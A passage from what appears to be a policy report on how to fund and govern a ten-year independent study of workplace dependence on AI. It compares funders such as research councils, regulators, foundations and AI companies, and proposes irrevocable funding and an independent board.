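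The published agenda mentions neither an independent board nor irrevocable funding, both of which would make a long study of dependence more credible. Anthropic could make the funding irrevocable by transferring the full amount at the start to a charity or university it doesn't control. If it instead paid $26 million in ten equal yearly installments and could stop at any time, researchers reporting an embarrassing result after the year 3 payment would risk losing the remaining $18.2 million.

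Funders differ in when they pay. Humanity AI plans to pay its grants upfront where feasible. AISI's Challenge Fund, which supports AI security research, normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones.

Funding that a company can't take back can also keep a failed study going. An independent board should therefore be able to end a project for reasons everyone agreed on beforehand, such as the loss of more than half its sites. Any remaining money would go to other research on the same subject, not back to Anthropic.

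The board would choose the projects as well. Its members should have no financial ties to AI companies and should serve one fixed term, so that none of them feels pressure to please Anthropic in order to be reappointed. Anthropic could choose the first members from a list drawn up by universities and unions, and the board could choose their successors. The company could comment on proposals but not vote on them.

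Anthropic should also keep access to its data separate from its grants. If only teams funded by Anthropic could get Claude usage records, researchers with other funders could not check those teams' work. If a study included users of several providers, no single company could end it by withdrawing its records.

Pooling money from several companies would reduce the influence of each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also fund it. If one of them left, most of the money would remain. But AI companies share an interest in heavy use of their products, so if they were the only funders, they could still avoid funding research on dependence. A board also can't stop researchers from hoping for a later grant or a job at one of the companies.

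### Who could pay for ten years

No single type of funder offers long commitments, good access and full independence:

| Candidate | Duration | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils | Can renew a study for decades, but it has to keep competing with others | Researchers negotiate their own | High, with peer review and university control of the results |
| Statistical agencies | Long, once a survey has a place in the regular budget | Can link official records, but seldom test people at work | High in publication, but governments can cut the budget |
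| Regulators | As long as the legal duty lasts | Can require records, and sometimes tests, from the organizations they oversee | High toward providers, but participants may fear penalties |
| Endowed institutes | Can commit their own income for decades | Voluntary agreements | High if no single donor controls them |
| Pooled philanthropy | Usually a few years | Good with communities and unions, weaker with employers and providers | Fairly high, though donors may prefer results that support their campaigns |
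| AI companies | Until their plans or finances change, unless the money is irrevocable | Best for usage records | Low without outside control |

Research councils have the most relevant experience. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed American families since 1968, largely with public research money that its team has had to win repeatedly. Councils are less used to paying for drills that interrupt an organization's work. AISI's arrangement may help with this, since two British funding bodies handled the reviews while AISI, which is inside government and has contacts in other departments, chose the projects.

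Statistical agencies are better suited to the yearly counts of staff, training and fallback than to the skill tests. Regulators also do research. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has a science centre that helps lead one of the 20 AISI projects, on AI in high-hazard industries. A regulator could also make a drill a condition for using AI in dangerous work. But people will try harder to hide a weakness from an inspector than from a researcher, so someone other than the regulator should hold the individual results, as in aviation.

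Endowed institutes can start without waiting for a call for proposals. AIR is paying for its century study itself but expects partners, possibly including private companies, to join later on terms that protect its independence. Assuming a payout of 4% a year, a permanent endowment for the worked design would need to be about $65 million to $170 million, which is more than most institutes could set aside for one subject.

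Some foundations could pay for this research. The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, or about $800 million for Ford, and even the expensive version of the program would take less than 1% of that. The MacArthur Foundation's *Five Finalists Announced in $100 Million Competition* describes a $100 million prize for a single project, which would pay for all ten years of either version or endow the cheaper one permanently. So foundations can afford longer grants than those in current calls, and the short terms reflect choices about how to spend money.

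A mixed arrangement would be easier to start. Participating employers could contribute staff time for tests and drills and forgo the payments to sites. These two items make up 31% to 39% of the budget, so $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year would still be needed in cash. A research council could pay for the fixed core of yearly measurements, which most needs continuity and independence. AI companies could pay for experiments with different ways of using AI, through a board they don't control. The core would then survive if the companies lost interest.

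Philanthropy would be most useful at the beginning. One foundation could pay for a year of legal work, pilot tests and baseline measurements at a few offices before they buy their AI, without committing to fund year 10. If the council then refused to fund the rest, another team could still use the baseline and return to the same offices with the same test files.
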